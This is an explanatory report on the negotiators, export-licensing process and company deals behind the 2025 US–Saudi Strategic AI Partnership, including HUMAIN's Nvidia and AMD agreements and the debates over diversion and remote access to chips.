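# Who Negotiated the 2025 US–Saudi Strategic AI Partnership

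## The agreements, the chip export rules and the people involved

Secretary of State Marco Rubio and the Saudi foreign minister, Prince Faisal bin Farhan, signed the US–Saudi Strategic AI Partnership in Washington in November 2025, six months after a first round of AI agreements in Riyadh. The US Commerce Department, under Howard Lutnick, decided which chips could go to Saudi Arabia. American firms such as the chipmaker Nvidia made deals with HUMAIN, the Saudi state-backed AI company that Tareq Amin runs. The negotiators are harder to name because, unlike signatures and export licences, conversations usually leave no public document. The most likely lead negotiators were David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, and Abdullah Alswaha, the Saudi communications minister, but this is inferred from the offices they held, which is weak evidence.

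The main dates are these:

- 12 May 2025: Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman launches HUMAIN.
- 13 May 2025: Trump arrives in Saudi Arabia, and HUMAIN announces partnerships with Nvidia and its rival AMD. On the same day the Commerce Department drops the AI diffusion rule, a Biden regulation on chip exports.
- November 2025: the crown prince visits Washington. Rubio and Prince Faisal sign the partnership, and the Commerce Department approves exports to HUMAIN counted as 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips.

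### Why a Saudi purchase needs Washington's consent

A chip such as the GB300 does enormous numbers of simple multiplications at once, which make up most of the work of training and running an AI model. Developers link thousands of these chips together in a data centre. A country that can't buy them in bulk will struggle to train a leading model. American firms design most of the best ones, so US export rules greatly affect other countries' AI plans.

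The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the chip export rules, issues export licences and monitors compliance. An export licence permits the shipment of a controlled product to a named buyer or country. BIS draws its main powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to a 2023 Federal Register notice.

BIS first restricted AI chip exports in October 2022, targeting China. A year later it extended the licence requirement to many more countries, effective 17 November 2023 (Gibson Dunn, *In Three New Rules BIS Continues Efforts to Reshape Global Semiconductor Supply*, 2023). *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023), a guide by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, lists Saudi Arabia among them. Exporters need a licence to ship advanced chips to any country in BIS country groups D:1 (national security concerns), D:4 (missile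 technology) or D:5 (arms embargoes), unless the country is also in A:5 or A:6, which hold closer partners. The requirement covers Saudi Arabia because it is in D:4 and in neither of the A groups.

The extension had more to do with China than with Riyadh. BIS was adding countries with a heightened risk of diversion to China, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Strengthens Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Controls*. Diversion is the movement of exported chips to a country or user that the licence doesn't allow. A related worry is remote access, where someone abroad uses the chips over a network without moving them. Rules about shipping goods are poorly suited to preventing that, which is one reason the conditions attached to a licence can matter as much as the licence itself.

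Under the 2023 rule, whether a chip needs a licence depends partly on its "total processing performance", which is roughly the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A data-centre chip that scores 4,800 or more needs a licence. Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, does about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. A second test, based on performance for a given area of chip, covers some smaller chips that a buyer could combine to the same effect. The GB300 is two product generations newer than the H100 and scores far above the 4,800 threshold.

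The American seller normally files the application, with HUMAIN as the proposed recipient. Under a 1995 executive order, the Departments of State, Defense and Energy can also review any application submitted to BIS, and each has 30 days after receiving one to recommend approval or denial. If the agencies disagree, the case goes to an interagency committee of officials, then to a committee at assistant-secretary level, then to a board of cabinet members chaired by the commerce secretary, and finally to the president. The order allows 90 days for the process before referral to the president.

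A White House AI adviser has no vote in that chain. An adviser can negotiate over chips and speak for the president, whom everyone in the chain works for, but the Commerce Department still has to license the exports. The negotiators and the licensing officials therefore need separate treatment.

### The AI diffusion rule and its end

In its last week in office, the Biden administration issued a much broader regulation, the AI diffusion rule. According to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*, it would have required a licence for certain advanced chips worldwide and imposed the first export controls on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. The rule divided countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy more or less freely, countries under arms embargo could buy almost nothing, and all other countries, including Saudi Arabia,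 were in the middle tier.

The rule limited each middle-tier country to 790 million points of total processing performance through 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s. HUMAIN's first plan with Nvidia was for several hundred thousand chips over five years, so it would have hit the limit early. However, the rule offered larger quotas to data-centre operators that passed separate vetting.

The AI Diffusion Rule never applied to a Saudi buyer. It dates from 15 January 2025 and companies had until 15 May to comply, but on 13 May the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it was rescinding the rule. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads the bureau, instructed enforcement officials not to enforce it, according to the announcement, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). BIS objected that the rule burdened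 American companies and harmed diplomatic relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". It promised a regulation to formalise the rescission and, later, a replacement rule. On the same day, it issued guidance to companies on protecting their supply chains against diversion and warned about allowing US chips to be used to train or run Chinese AI models.

Dropping the diffusion rule removed limits that exporters did not yet have to follow and left the 2023 licence requirement in place. HUMAIN's suppliers therefore still needed licences on 14 May, and the approval of 35,000 chips came only in November. In *Saudi Arabia wants to build its post-oil future*, Fortune's Sharon Goldman (2025) reported that Trump, on the day he landed, granted HUMAIN increased access to advanced American chips and eased Biden-era restrictions. That is a fair description of the politics,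 but it overstates the legal change.

Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Goldman that Saudi Arabia had been lobbying to get off the restricted list since Trump took office. Egan thought some partnership with the Gulf states made sense on security grounds, but she feared that Washington would give up its restrictions for a short-term trade deal and lose the leverage they provided. OpenAI, by contrast, had argued in January that Gulf money would flow to China if the United States didn't take it. The licence requirement was still in place after May, so Washington kept at least the formal part of its leverage, and each large shipment remained open to negotiation.

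### The Saudi side

Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman is prime minister and chairs both the Public Investment Fund (PIF), the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, and HUMAIN, the company it founded. He could therefore make a commitment on AI as head of government, investor or company chairman, and it isn't always obvious which.

The roles of the officials below him are more distinct. Abdullah Alswaha heads the Ministry of Communications and Information Technology, so AI falls within his portfolio. Prince Faisal bin Farhan, as foreign minister, was the natural person to sign a document with the US secretary of state. Princess Reema bint Bandar was ambassador in Washington in 2025. Yasir Al-Rumayyan controlled the money as governor of PIF. In 2025 he was also chairman of Aramco, the state oil company, which was then arranging to buy a stake in HUMAIN.

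The Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA), whose president in 2025 was Abdullah Alghamdi, is the government body for data and AI policy. Its researchers built ALLaM, a large language model for Arabic, which HUMAIN now develops and counts among its main products. It remains unclear whether SDAIA officials also took part in the talks with the Americans, and the handover of ALLaM isn't evidence either way.

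### The US side

On the American side the White House advisers have mostly changed jobs since 2025, while the commerce secretary has not.

David Sacks, who founded the venture capital firm Craft Ventures, was the White House "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency. He was a special government employee, which limited him to 130 days of work, and he did not work them consecutively. His term ended in March 2026 (Mitchell (2026), in *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*), and he became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. He may have kept his influence after leaving the post, as the journalist Shakeel Hashim still described him as a Trump AI adviser in November 2026 (Hashim (2026), in *Innovation Council's directors include execs at David Sacks' VC firm*).

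Sriram Krishnan worked alongside Sacks. Trump appointed him senior policy adviser for AI at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy in December 2024, according to his Milken Institute speaker biography, *Sriram Krishnan*. Before that he was a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported on 18 June that he planned to leave by the end of that month.

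Michael Kratsios directed the office where Krishnan worked, according to the event introduction in CSIS's *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios*. He came to the job from Scale AI, an American data company that announced a Saudi office the day before Trump's visit. In March 2026 Mitchell described him as the president's science and technology adviser and the council's other co-chair.

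In October 2026, Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as the new AI czar and put him in charge of a new White House body for dealing with AI, the "Super Intelligence Force" (Duster, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*).

Howard Lutnick is still commerce secretary. The U.S. Department of Commerce (2026) announced on 3 December 2026 that he would testify before the Senate Banking Committee on 17 December. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) answers to him, and he has been willing to use its powers himself. Axios reported that in June 2026 he signed the letter imposing export controls on the AI company Anthropic. His staying in office probably matters more to Saudi Arabia than the turnover at the White House, because any further shipment of controlled chips has to go through his department.

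The two remaining people are State Department officials. Marco Rubio was secretary of state throughout 2025. Jacob Helberg became under secretary for economic affairs in October, so he could have worked on the Washington agreement as an official, but he was still a nominee when Trump was in Riyadh in May.

### HUMAIN

The timing of HUMAIN's launch was almost certainly deliberate. The crown prince presented the company on 12 May 2025, and by the next evening the American president was in Riyadh and HUMAIN had Nvidia and AMD as partners. Jensen Huang, then chief executive of Nvidia, and AMD's Lisa Su had both travelled there for the investment forum. (Nvidia announced Huang's resignation in November 2026.) Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told Goldman that PIF's role as founder was a sign of how much the government cared about the project. That role also gave American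 companies a single buyer backed by state money.

Tareq Amin, HUMAIN's chief executive from the start, is a Jordanian-American who made his career in telephone networks. According to his Milken Institute biography, he worked in network planning at T-Mobile, then at the Chinese equipment maker Huawei, and then on technology development and automation at Reliance Jio in India. He next moved to the Japanese group Rakuten, where he launched Rakuten Symphony, which sells network software to other operators, in August 2021. He also became chief executive of Rakuten Mobile in 2022. His last post before HUMAIN was as head of Aramco Digital, the technology subsidiary of the oil company that would become HUMAIN's second shareholder. He therefore came to HUMAIN with experience of building large networks and buying equipment for them.

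Aramco's purchase of a 49% stake in HUMAIN became public in October 2025, and Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain* (2026) reported its completion on 1 November 2026. PIF keeps 51%. Aramco is paying $2.6 billion in cash into HUMAIN during 2026 and also contributing computing and other digital assets, according to the press release in *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection* (Abdel Azim, 2026). When Rubio and Prince Faisal signed in November 2025, Aramco had announced its investment but was not yet a shareholder. The purchase changes control of HUMAIN less than the percentages might suggest, because the Saudi state also owns most of Aramco.

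The company's ambitions have grown along with its funding. In May 2025 HUMAIN and Nvidia spoke of data centres with up to 500 megawatts of capacity over five years. The 2026 press release gives a target of 3 gigawatts by 2030 across all suppliers. HUMAIN has already opened a cloud service on Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra systems and has AMD chips serving customers inside the kingdom, according to TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin's Humain flexes its AI muscle* (2026).

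HUMAIN is also preparing to sell shares to the public. Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026) reported in September that the company had not set a firm timetable or a size for the offering.

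## Riyadh, May 2025: the first chip agreements

### Who took part

David Sacks reached Riyadh before the president did. On Monday 12 May, the day HUMAIN launched, Abdullah Alswaha received him and the two discussed a "strategic partnership" in AI, according to Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia's AlSwaha and White House AI advisor David Sachs* (2025). Most of the article describes a tour that included a state research centre, some start-ups, a programming academy and a meeting with Saudi astronauts, and it does not mention chips.

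On Tuesday the two men shared a stage at the Saudi-US Investment Forum. Sacks argued that the most powerful Silicon Valley companies became powerful by persuading others to build on their products, and that the United States should do the same with friendly countries, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia, US explore ways to build next generation of AI* (2025). He also welcomed the end of the AI diffusion rule. Alswaha said AI played a vital role in the partnership with the United States, according to *White House AI and Crypto Czar Highlights Saudi-US Partnership in Advancing AI* (2025), a notice from his ministry, MCIT.

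These appearances are good evidence that Alswaha was Sacks's main host, but weaker evidence that he was the main Saudi negotiator, because ministers often receive visitors and join panels while others negotiate.

The main sources on the bargaining itself are two news reports from the end of that week. The New York Times report, which the Oman Observer ran as *Is Trump trading away America's tech future?* (2025), named Sacks and Sriram Krishnan as the negotiators of the Gulf deals. It also said that Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had been involved in talks on the sidelines of Trump's trip. Bloomberg's 16 May report, *Trump Rush to Cut AI Gulf Deals Opens Rift With China Hawks* (Bloomberg Law, 2025), which NDTV carried in full, described Sacks's role a little more cautiously, as "helping lead the talks" and as one of the central players on the ground.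 It didn't mention Krishnan.

Both reports rely heavily on anonymous sources. Bloomberg interviewed nearly a dozen people. The New York Times spoke to nine current and former US officials who were worried about the deals, and it cited smaller groups for particular claims, such as five people for the state of the Saudi talks and two for what the Gulf governments had offered. Some of these people may have talked to both outlets, so they can't all be counted as independent sources. The New York Times also gave no source for its statement that Sacks and Krishnan did the negotiating. The two outlets agree about Sacks, and his presence in Riyadh is on the public record, but only the New York Times reported Krishnan's role.

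Another difficulty is that both reports cover Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) together. Altman's conversations probably concerned the UAE, where OpenAI was considering a large project, more than Saudi Arabia, where it wasn't among the companies announcing deals with HUMAIN. Several of the most striking claims about Sacks also concern only the UAE, including his reported openness to a Taiwanese chip factory there and his reported wish to steer the group that would write the detailed security rules.

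According to the New York Times, the United States and Saudi Arabia were still discussing a larger contract for AI technology later that week, after Trump had left Riyadh. The Strategic AI Partnership of November may have grown out of those discussions.

### What each side asked for

The Saudis and Emiratis wanted chips and made two offers in return. They told the Americans that using US chips and AI models in the Gulf would help US companies reach new customers across the region. They also offered security guarantees that would let the United States account for where the chips were and how they were used. The guarantees were potentially very valuable, because exporting countries find it hard to control the location and use of chips after delivery. Their value would depend on how American officials could check compliance, and the New York Times gave no details of that.

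The Americans pressed Saudi Arabia and the UAE to balance big chip purchases with investment in the United States. The UAE accepted a formal rule that it would financially support one data centre in the United States for every one built for a US company in the Middle East. The New York Times reported no such rule for Saudi Arabia.

Saudi Arabia's public promise was much looser. The White House's *Fact Sheet* on the visit announced a Saudi commitment to invest $600 billion in the United States. Under that heading it listed a plan by DataVolt, a Saudi data-centre company, to put $20 billion into American AI data centres and energy infrastructure, and $80 billion that DataVolt and five American companies, including Google and Oracle, were committing to technology in both countries. The fact sheet doesn't name any AI negotiator or set out any terms for chips.

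The $600 billion figure should be discounted somewhat. The priced items in the fact sheet total about $283 billion, half of it for arms that Saudi Arabia would buy, though the White House said the list was partial. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), in *How to Gauge Whether Trump's AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries*, an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, warned that investment totals of this kind often include projects already under way. They thought it would be a mistake to trade large quantities of chips for such promises, and preferred that Washington ask for limits on Gulf investment in Chinese AI and semiconductors.

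### The Huawei proposal

In the most specific account of the Saudi talks, Saudi officials suggested at one point that they might install American chips in facilities that also contained hardware from Huawei, the Chinese technology company at the centre of Washington's efforts to hold back Chinese AI. The people who described the meeting to Bloomberg, whose report NDTV carried, said this hardware wasn't Huawei's AI chips.

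The US delegation rejected the idea on the spot. Afterwards, Sacks suggested that the American team should at least evaluate it.

Officials disagreed about what he meant. Some took him to be proposing a technical assessment of the security risk, a reasonable step before refusing a partner's request. Others thought he was dismissing the reasons for the concern. Officials who treated Huawei as a red line found even exploring the possibility unacceptable. The proposal was not in the accord as of mid-May, and Amin later made his own pledge about Huawei.

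The risk depends a lot on what the hardware was. The network linking the chips poses more risk than storage or office equipment in the same building, because it carries everything the chips send to each other. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy argued that companies building major data centres with US chips shouldn't use networking technology from blacklisted firms such as Huawei. Bloomberg's sources didn't say what kind of equipment the Saudis had in mind, so it's hard to judge whether Sacks's suggestion was careless or sensible.

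Bloomberg's account does not name the Saudi officials or give a date, and neither Sacks nor the Saudi government responded to its request for comment. If the account is right, Sacks was not deciding alone, because the delegation's view on Huawei prevailed over his willingness to look at the idea.

### The company deals

The companies published their own announcements, so it is much easier to say who spoke for these deals than who negotiated between the governments.

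| US company | Executives quoted | What was announced | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Jensen Huang, Tareq Amin | 18,000 GB300 chips first, several hundred thousand chips over five years | Partnership |
| AMD | Lisa Su, Tareq Amin | Up to $10 billion for 500 megawatts of computing over five years | "Agreement" |
| Amazon Web Services | Matt Garman, Tareq Amin | More than $5 billion for an "AI Zone" | Plan to invest |
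| Qualcomm | Cristiano Amon, Tareq Amin | Data centres and chips for HUMAIN, and a chip design centre | Signed memorandum of understanding |
| Supermicro | Charles Liang | $20 billion of server equipment for DataVolt | Signed, non-binding memorandum of understanding |

Amin appears in all four HUMAIN announcements, which makes him the clearest counterpart to the American executives. Alswaha is quoted in the Amazon and Qualcomm announcements. His ministry was also a party to the Qualcomm agreement, because it was to set up the design centre with Qualcomm.

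None of the announcements shows a binding order for a stated number of chips at a stated price. NVIDIA (2025) came closest, describing the 18,000 chips as the first phase of its programme with HUMAIN, but it gave no price or delivery date and warned investors that its statements about the partnership were not guarantees. In the same release, Nvidia announced a smaller deal that has attracted less attention, under which it and SDAIA would deploy up to 5,000 Blackwell chips for a government AI system. The release quotes SDAIA's president, Abdullah Alghamdi, on the deal, so his agency was dealing with at least one American chipmaker, whatever part it had in the talks between governments.

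Even the first phase was large by the standards of the diffusion rule, which Washington was dropping. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy put the GB200, the GB300's predecessor, at about 2.5 H100s. At that rate, 18,000 chips equal about 45,000 H100s, close to the rule's basic limit of 50,000 for a whole middle-tier country. They thought this was enough for serious commercial AI but not enough to threaten the American lead. They worried more about the later phases, since a company with over 400,000 H100-equivalents within two years would be on its way to building frontier data centres.

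AMD (2025) used firmer language, announcing an agreement under which it and HUMAIN "will invest up to $10B". HUMAIN would provide the data centres and power, and AMD the chips and software. The release doesn't give each company's share of the investment, and "up to" means the total could be much lower. It also lists export regulations and licensing requirements among the factors that could change the outcome.

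That warning was more accurate than SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia, AMD and Amazon to cash in on Saudi Arabia's AI hub* (2025), which reported that the two chipmakers had the "green light" to ship. The Commerce Department still had to approve the deals, as Axios' *Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home* noted that week.

Amazon and Qualcomm made it plainer that they were announcing intentions. Amazon's *AWS and HUMAIN announce groundbreaking AI Zone to accelerate AI adoption* refers to "plans to invest", on top of the $5.3 billion Amazon was already spending on data centres in the kingdom. Six months later, Amazon's *AWS and HUMAIN expand partnership with NVIDIA AI infrastructure* (2025) still called the zone "planned". A more recent item in Amazon's *Latest news about AWS* includes a commitment to deliver up to 50 megawatts there by 2028. Qualcomm (2025) signed its memorandum at the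 forum "with the intent to enter a strategic collaboration". In October, Qualcomm and HUMAIN followed it with a plan to deploy AI infrastructure in Saudi Arabia.

The DataVolt deal shows how far apart two accounts of the same document can be. On 13 May DataVolt announced the signing of a multi-year partnership agreement with the server maker Supermicro, "valued at $20 billion", in a statement that appears in insideHPC's *Saudi Data Center Company DataVolt in $20B Deal with Supermicro* (2025). Three days later Supermicro (2025) called it a memorandum of understanding, said that the two companies had yet to negotiate definitive agreements, and told investors that the memorandum was not binding. The $20 billion was its estimate of what the products would be worth at a minimum. (This is separate from the $20 billion that DataVolt planned to invest in the United States, although the figures are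 the same and the announcements came on the same day.)

### The dispute inside the administration

Some of the American officials who objected to the Gulf deals were concerned mainly about the terms. The Saudi and UAE accords contained general language barring Chinese firms from using the chips, but these officials thought too many details were unsettled and wanted legally binding provisions before any announcement, according to the Bloomberg report in NDTV. Other officials doubted that so many chips should leave the United States at all.

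Some officials also accused Sacks and Krishnan of "freelancing", as the New York Times put it, by going around other advisers to negotiate with Gulf governments over details that their colleagues didn't support. The accusers opposed the deals and had reason to exaggerate. But the accusation would be odd if the two men were only passing on instructions, so it is some evidence that they shaped the terms.

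Sacks mainly argued that countries with AI ambitions would buy from China if they couldn't buy from the United States. On stage with Alswaha, he said that America needed its friends to want to build on its technology. Huang similarly argued that the American lead in chips was shrinking and that restrictions would hand markets to Huawei.

This may have been right as a forecast, but China couldn't have filled the Saudi order in May 2025. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* described Malaysia's plan for the first deployment of Huawei AI chips outside China. The plan involved 3,000 chips, a sixth as many as HUMAIN's first Nvidia order, and they were less advanced than Nvidia's latest. Huawei's manufacturer was on course to make about 400,000 AI chips that year, probably too few to meet demand within China.

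The officials on the other side argued that the American lead allowed Washington to insist on concessions and firm security promises, as long as other countries had no real alternative. Their argument was stronger, at least for the first phase. Saudi Arabia could not get 18,000 comparable chips elsewhere, so taking a few more months to settle binding terms would have carried little risk of losing the customer. If the lead was shrinking, as Sacks and Huang believed, that was another reason to get the terms early.

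Opponents who lost the argument in Riyadh could still resist through the licensing process, in which several agencies have a say. Bloomberg expected them to do so, and Just Security suggested that they might slow approvals or add security and monitoring conditions. The Commerce Department did not approve chips for HUMAIN until six months later. That delay is consistent with such resistance, but working out the conditions could have taken as long anyway.

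### Counting server racks

Sacks also said at the forum that preventing the diversion of chips to China was important but not difficult, because someone could visit the data centre and count the server racks. ChinaTalk's *About That AI Middle East Deal* quotes a fuller version of this argument, which he wrote after the Bloomberg report. He argued that modern AI supercomputers are eight feet tall and weigh two tons, so nobody can smuggle them like diamonds in a briefcase. He thought a security agreement and a "trust but verify" approach would be enough.

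This is a reasonable answer to the worry that whole racks might disappear, but it works less well for the chips inside them. As ChinaTalk pointed out, someone could replace the chips with dummies, and a visitor counting racks wouldn't notice. An inspector would have to open the machines or run software that makes each chip identify itself.

Inspections also require enough staff, even in Saudi Arabia, where Americans can inspect sites much more easily than in China. ChinaTalk's Jordan Schneider recalled a 2022 interview in which Kevin Wolf, a former BIS official, mentioned that the Commerce Department had two people in China to do site visits. Schneider added that the bureau's budget had barely changed since.

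The larger problem is remote access. A Chinese company in Shenzhen could rent time on chips in Riyadh, and an auditor checking the racks would find none missing. To detect this, the auditor would need to know who the customers are, who owns them and how much computing they use. CFR's *Trump's AI Gamble in the Gulf Reshapes U.S. Tech Strategy* (2025), published a few weeks after the May 2025 agreements, referred to "ample evidence" that Chinese firms were already using shell entities to reach advanced US chips through cloud providers in Southeast Asia.

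US export law did little to close this gap. According to CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), cloud companies had understood for nearly twenty years that providing computing power over a network does not count as an export. The accord's general language barring Chinese firms suggests that the negotiators had thought about the problem, and in that respect the accord was better than Sacks's public defence of it. But verifying a promise about customers requires checking the customers, which counting racks does not do.

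Rather than ban Chinese customers completely, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy wanted to stop them from training advanced models remotely and from using the chips for military or intelligence work, while leaving ordinary cloud services open to them. They reasoned, much as Sacks did in arguing for chip sales, that customers who use foreign cloud services remain dependent on them. This approach would require closer monitoring than a ban, since the data-centre operator would have to know what its customers were doing as well as who they were.

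Washington later moved to regulate remote access directly. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to let the government extend export controls to remote access, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. In November 2026 the administration issued its own rule to stop companies from getting around the existing restrictions through data centres in third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that exporters now need a licence for advanced chips going into data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another arms-embargoed country. Overseas data centres that serve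 such companies must also identify their end users, Tang (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, welcomed the rule in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) and said China had been exploiting such loopholes for years.

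## Washington, November 2025: the signed AI partnership

### The slow months after Riyadh

The agreements from Trump's May visit moved more slowly than people in the Gulf had hoped. In AGSI's *Firmer Details Emerge on U.S.-Gulf AI Cooperation*, the Gulf specialist Robert Mogielnicki writes that observers blamed China's role in the region and bureaucratic resistance inside the US government, among other things. The bureaucratic explanation fits Bloomberg's prediction in May that opponents would use the licensing process to resist, but Mogielnicki gives no example of an official holding up Saudi chips.

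In October the Wall Street Journal reported progress in the Saudi talks, although some US officials still worried that China would gain access to American technology through the kingdom. The UAE was further ahead. BIS had given Nvidia a licence to export there, according to Middle East Eye's *US approves AI chip exports to UAE*, which also relayed the Journal's report.

The most detailed explanation of the delays concerns only the UAE. According to investingLive (2025), which summarised another Wall Street Journal report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick insisted that the Emiratis finalise their investments in the United States before he would approve their chips, which frustrated Jensen Huang and the White House AI adviser, David Sacks. There is no similar report about Saudi Arabia, so we can't assume that Lutnick made the same demand of Riyadh. The episode suggests, however, that Lutnick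 could hold up a deal that Sacks wanted.

### Alswaha's October meetings

Abdullah Alswaha visited the United States in October, where he met chipmakers and then White House officials. He discussed high-performance computing and AI with Lisa Su of AMD, according to MCIT's *Minister of communications Meets with AMD Chair and CEO to Strengthen Partnership* (2025), dated 14 October. On 16 October he discussed AI infrastructure with Nvidia's Huang, as Saudi Gazette's *Saudi IT minister meets Nvidia CEO to explore AI partnership* (2025) reported the next day.

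MCIT's *Communications Minister Discusses with White House Officials Strengthening Saudi-U.S. Partnership in AI* (2025), a ministry notice dated 21 October, describes the White House meetings. Alswaha talked to Michael Kratsios about innovation policy and scientific cooperation, and to Sacks about strengthening the two countries' "strategic partnership" in AI and technology. Princess Reema bint Bandar, the Saudi ambassador, attended.

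These accounts are good evidence that Alswaha had direct access to the heads of two chipmakers and to two senior presidential advisers in the weeks before the partnership. They mention no terms or draft agreement, and the White House notice doesn't mention chips. A ministry's notices would also naturally feature its own minister, whoever else was negotiating.

"Strategic partnership" seems to be a stock phrase in Saudi announcements rather than an early reference to the document the two countries signed a month later. The ministry also used it for Alswaha's talks with AMD, and Saudi Gazette used it for his meeting with Huang.

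No Commerce Department official appears in any of the three accounts, although that department had to approve the chips. Al Majalla's *Buying a brain* lists more participants in the chip talks. It places the Commerce Department and the National Security Council on the US side, with Nvidia supplying technical specifications, and the communications ministry, SDAIA and HUMAIN on the Saudi side. If this is right, SDAIA did take part in the talks with the Americans. However, the magazine names no individual negotiators and gives no source for the list. It also reports an agreement for nearly 18,000 chips, about half the number the Commerce Department approved, so its account needs confirmation.

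Tareq Amin was also lobbying for HUMAIN's access to the chips. Bloomberg's *MBS's Pivot to AI Hinges on Trump Deal to Import US Chips* (2025), published on the morning of the summit, reported that he was heading to the White House that week to help convince the administration. This doesn't show that he worked on the agreement between the governments.

### The White House meeting

Trump received Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman on Tuesday 18 November. Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia and US seal major AI and civil nuclear agreements* (2025) lists these participants in the talks:

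- **Saudi Arabia:** Energy Minister Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman, Princess Reema, Foreign Minister Prince Faisal bin Farhan, National Security Adviser Musaed Al-Aiban, Commerce Minister Majid Al-Qasabi, Finance Minister Mohammed Al-Jadaan and PIF governor Yasir Al-Rumayyan.
- **United States:** Vice President JD Vance; the secretaries of state (Marco Rubio), war (Pete Hegseth), the Treasury (Scott Bessent) and energy (Chris Wright); Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff; and Steve Witkoff, his Middle East envoy.

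Alswaha, Sacks and Lutnick are not on the list, which may be incomplete. Even if it is complete, their absence wouldn't mean much, because the summit also dealt with defence, nuclear power and investment, and officials had presumably finished most of the AI text by then. Alswaha did attend the investment forum that accompanied the visit, according to Al Majalla. In these sources, only Princess Reema appears at both the October meetings and the summit, though attending such meetings is part of an ambassador's job.

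Reporters in the Oval Office asked Trump about the chips. "We are working on that," he replied, and said the deal would involve "certain levels of chips", according to a Bloomberg report in The Japan Times (2025). The crown prince said Saudi Arabia would spend $50 billion on semiconductors "in the short term", as Washington Technology's *US and Saudi Arabia commit to new AI agreement* (2025) reported. He did not give dates or name suppliers.

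### One document or two

Sources agree that Rubio and Prince Faisal signed the Strategic AI Partnership, but differ on the day. Arab News' *Saudi Arabia and US sign 'Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership'* (2025) and Digital Policy Alert's *United States and Saudi Arabia announced strategic Artificial Intelligence partnership* date the signing to Wednesday 19 November. A Saudi Gazette article dates it to Tuesday, on the sidelines of the leaders' meeting.

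The State Department's media note, *Joint Statement* (2025), is dated Wednesday 19 November, and MLex's *US signs strategic partnership on AI with Saudi Arabia* (2025) timed it at 19:45 GMT, mid-afternoon in Washington. The ministers made the statement "on the occasion of the signing" but did not say which day they signed. They could have signed on Tuesday and issued the statement on Wednesday, in which case some writers may have mistaken the statement's date for the signing date. Wednesday has more support as the signing date, but only the statement's date is certain.

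The agreement's name is unclear. On Tuesday the White House announced in a fact sheet that the United States and Saudi Arabia had signed an "AI Memorandum of Understanding". The State Department's note the next day referred only to a Strategic AI Partnership. Mogielnicki treats the memorandum and the partnership as separate events on successive days.

The partnership and the AI memorandum are probably the same document. Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia secures access to cutting-edge American AI systems under strategic agreement* (2025) describes the partnership in the White House's words for the memorandum. Arab News' *The full list of Saudi-US deals clinched in Washington* (2025) has an entry under each name, but this is weak evidence of two documents because it also lists the nuclear and minerals agreements twice, first among the government agreements and again by sector. No separate signatory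 of a memorandum has emerged. The House Republican Policy Committee's summary of the visit, *Strengthening the U.S. – Saudi Arabia Partnership*, names Wright and Prince Abdulaziz as signatories of the nuclear declaration but names no one for the AI memorandum.

A memorandum of understanding usually records governments' intentions without creating legal obligations. If the partnership is one, Saudi Arabia probably gained no enforceable right to American chips.

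### What the partnership covers

Neither government appears to have published the agreement. When Washington Technology asked for more information, the White House replied that no further details were available. Only short descriptions of the agreement are public, and they differ in emphasis.

| Subject | Joint statement | Saudi Gazette's account | White House fact sheet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | "Supply of advanced semiconductors" | More access to advanced AI chips inside the kingdom | Access to "world-leading American systems" |
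| Applications | AI for health, education, energy, mining and transport | No specific uses | No specific uses |
| Infrastructure | AI clusters for local, regional and global customers | Very large data centres | No details |
| Skills | "Building national capabilities" | Joint research and transfer of knowledge to Saudi institutions and from them | No details |
| Investment | "High-value investments" between the two countries | A central role for American investors and technology companies | No AI-specific commitment |
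| Security | "Shared security commitments" | No details | Protection of US technology "from foreign influence" |

The joint statement gives no number of chips and no timetable. But the people who spoke to Bloomberg just before the signing said the US government would look favourably on applications for a negotiated volume of chips, and one of them expected it to approve tens of thousands. If they were right, the two sides had agreed on a quantity that they left out of the statement, though the US had not committed to granting the licences.

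Mogielnicki asked whether the governments had privately agreed on a longer schedule of exports, or whether Washington had approved a small amount to keep its leverage. The approval announced that week covered the equivalent of 35,000 GB300 chips. That was far fewer than HUMAIN wanted, which fits the leverage explanation somewhat better. The governments may still have agreed on a private schedule, since Washington could have made later shipments depend on how HUMAIN handled the first ones.

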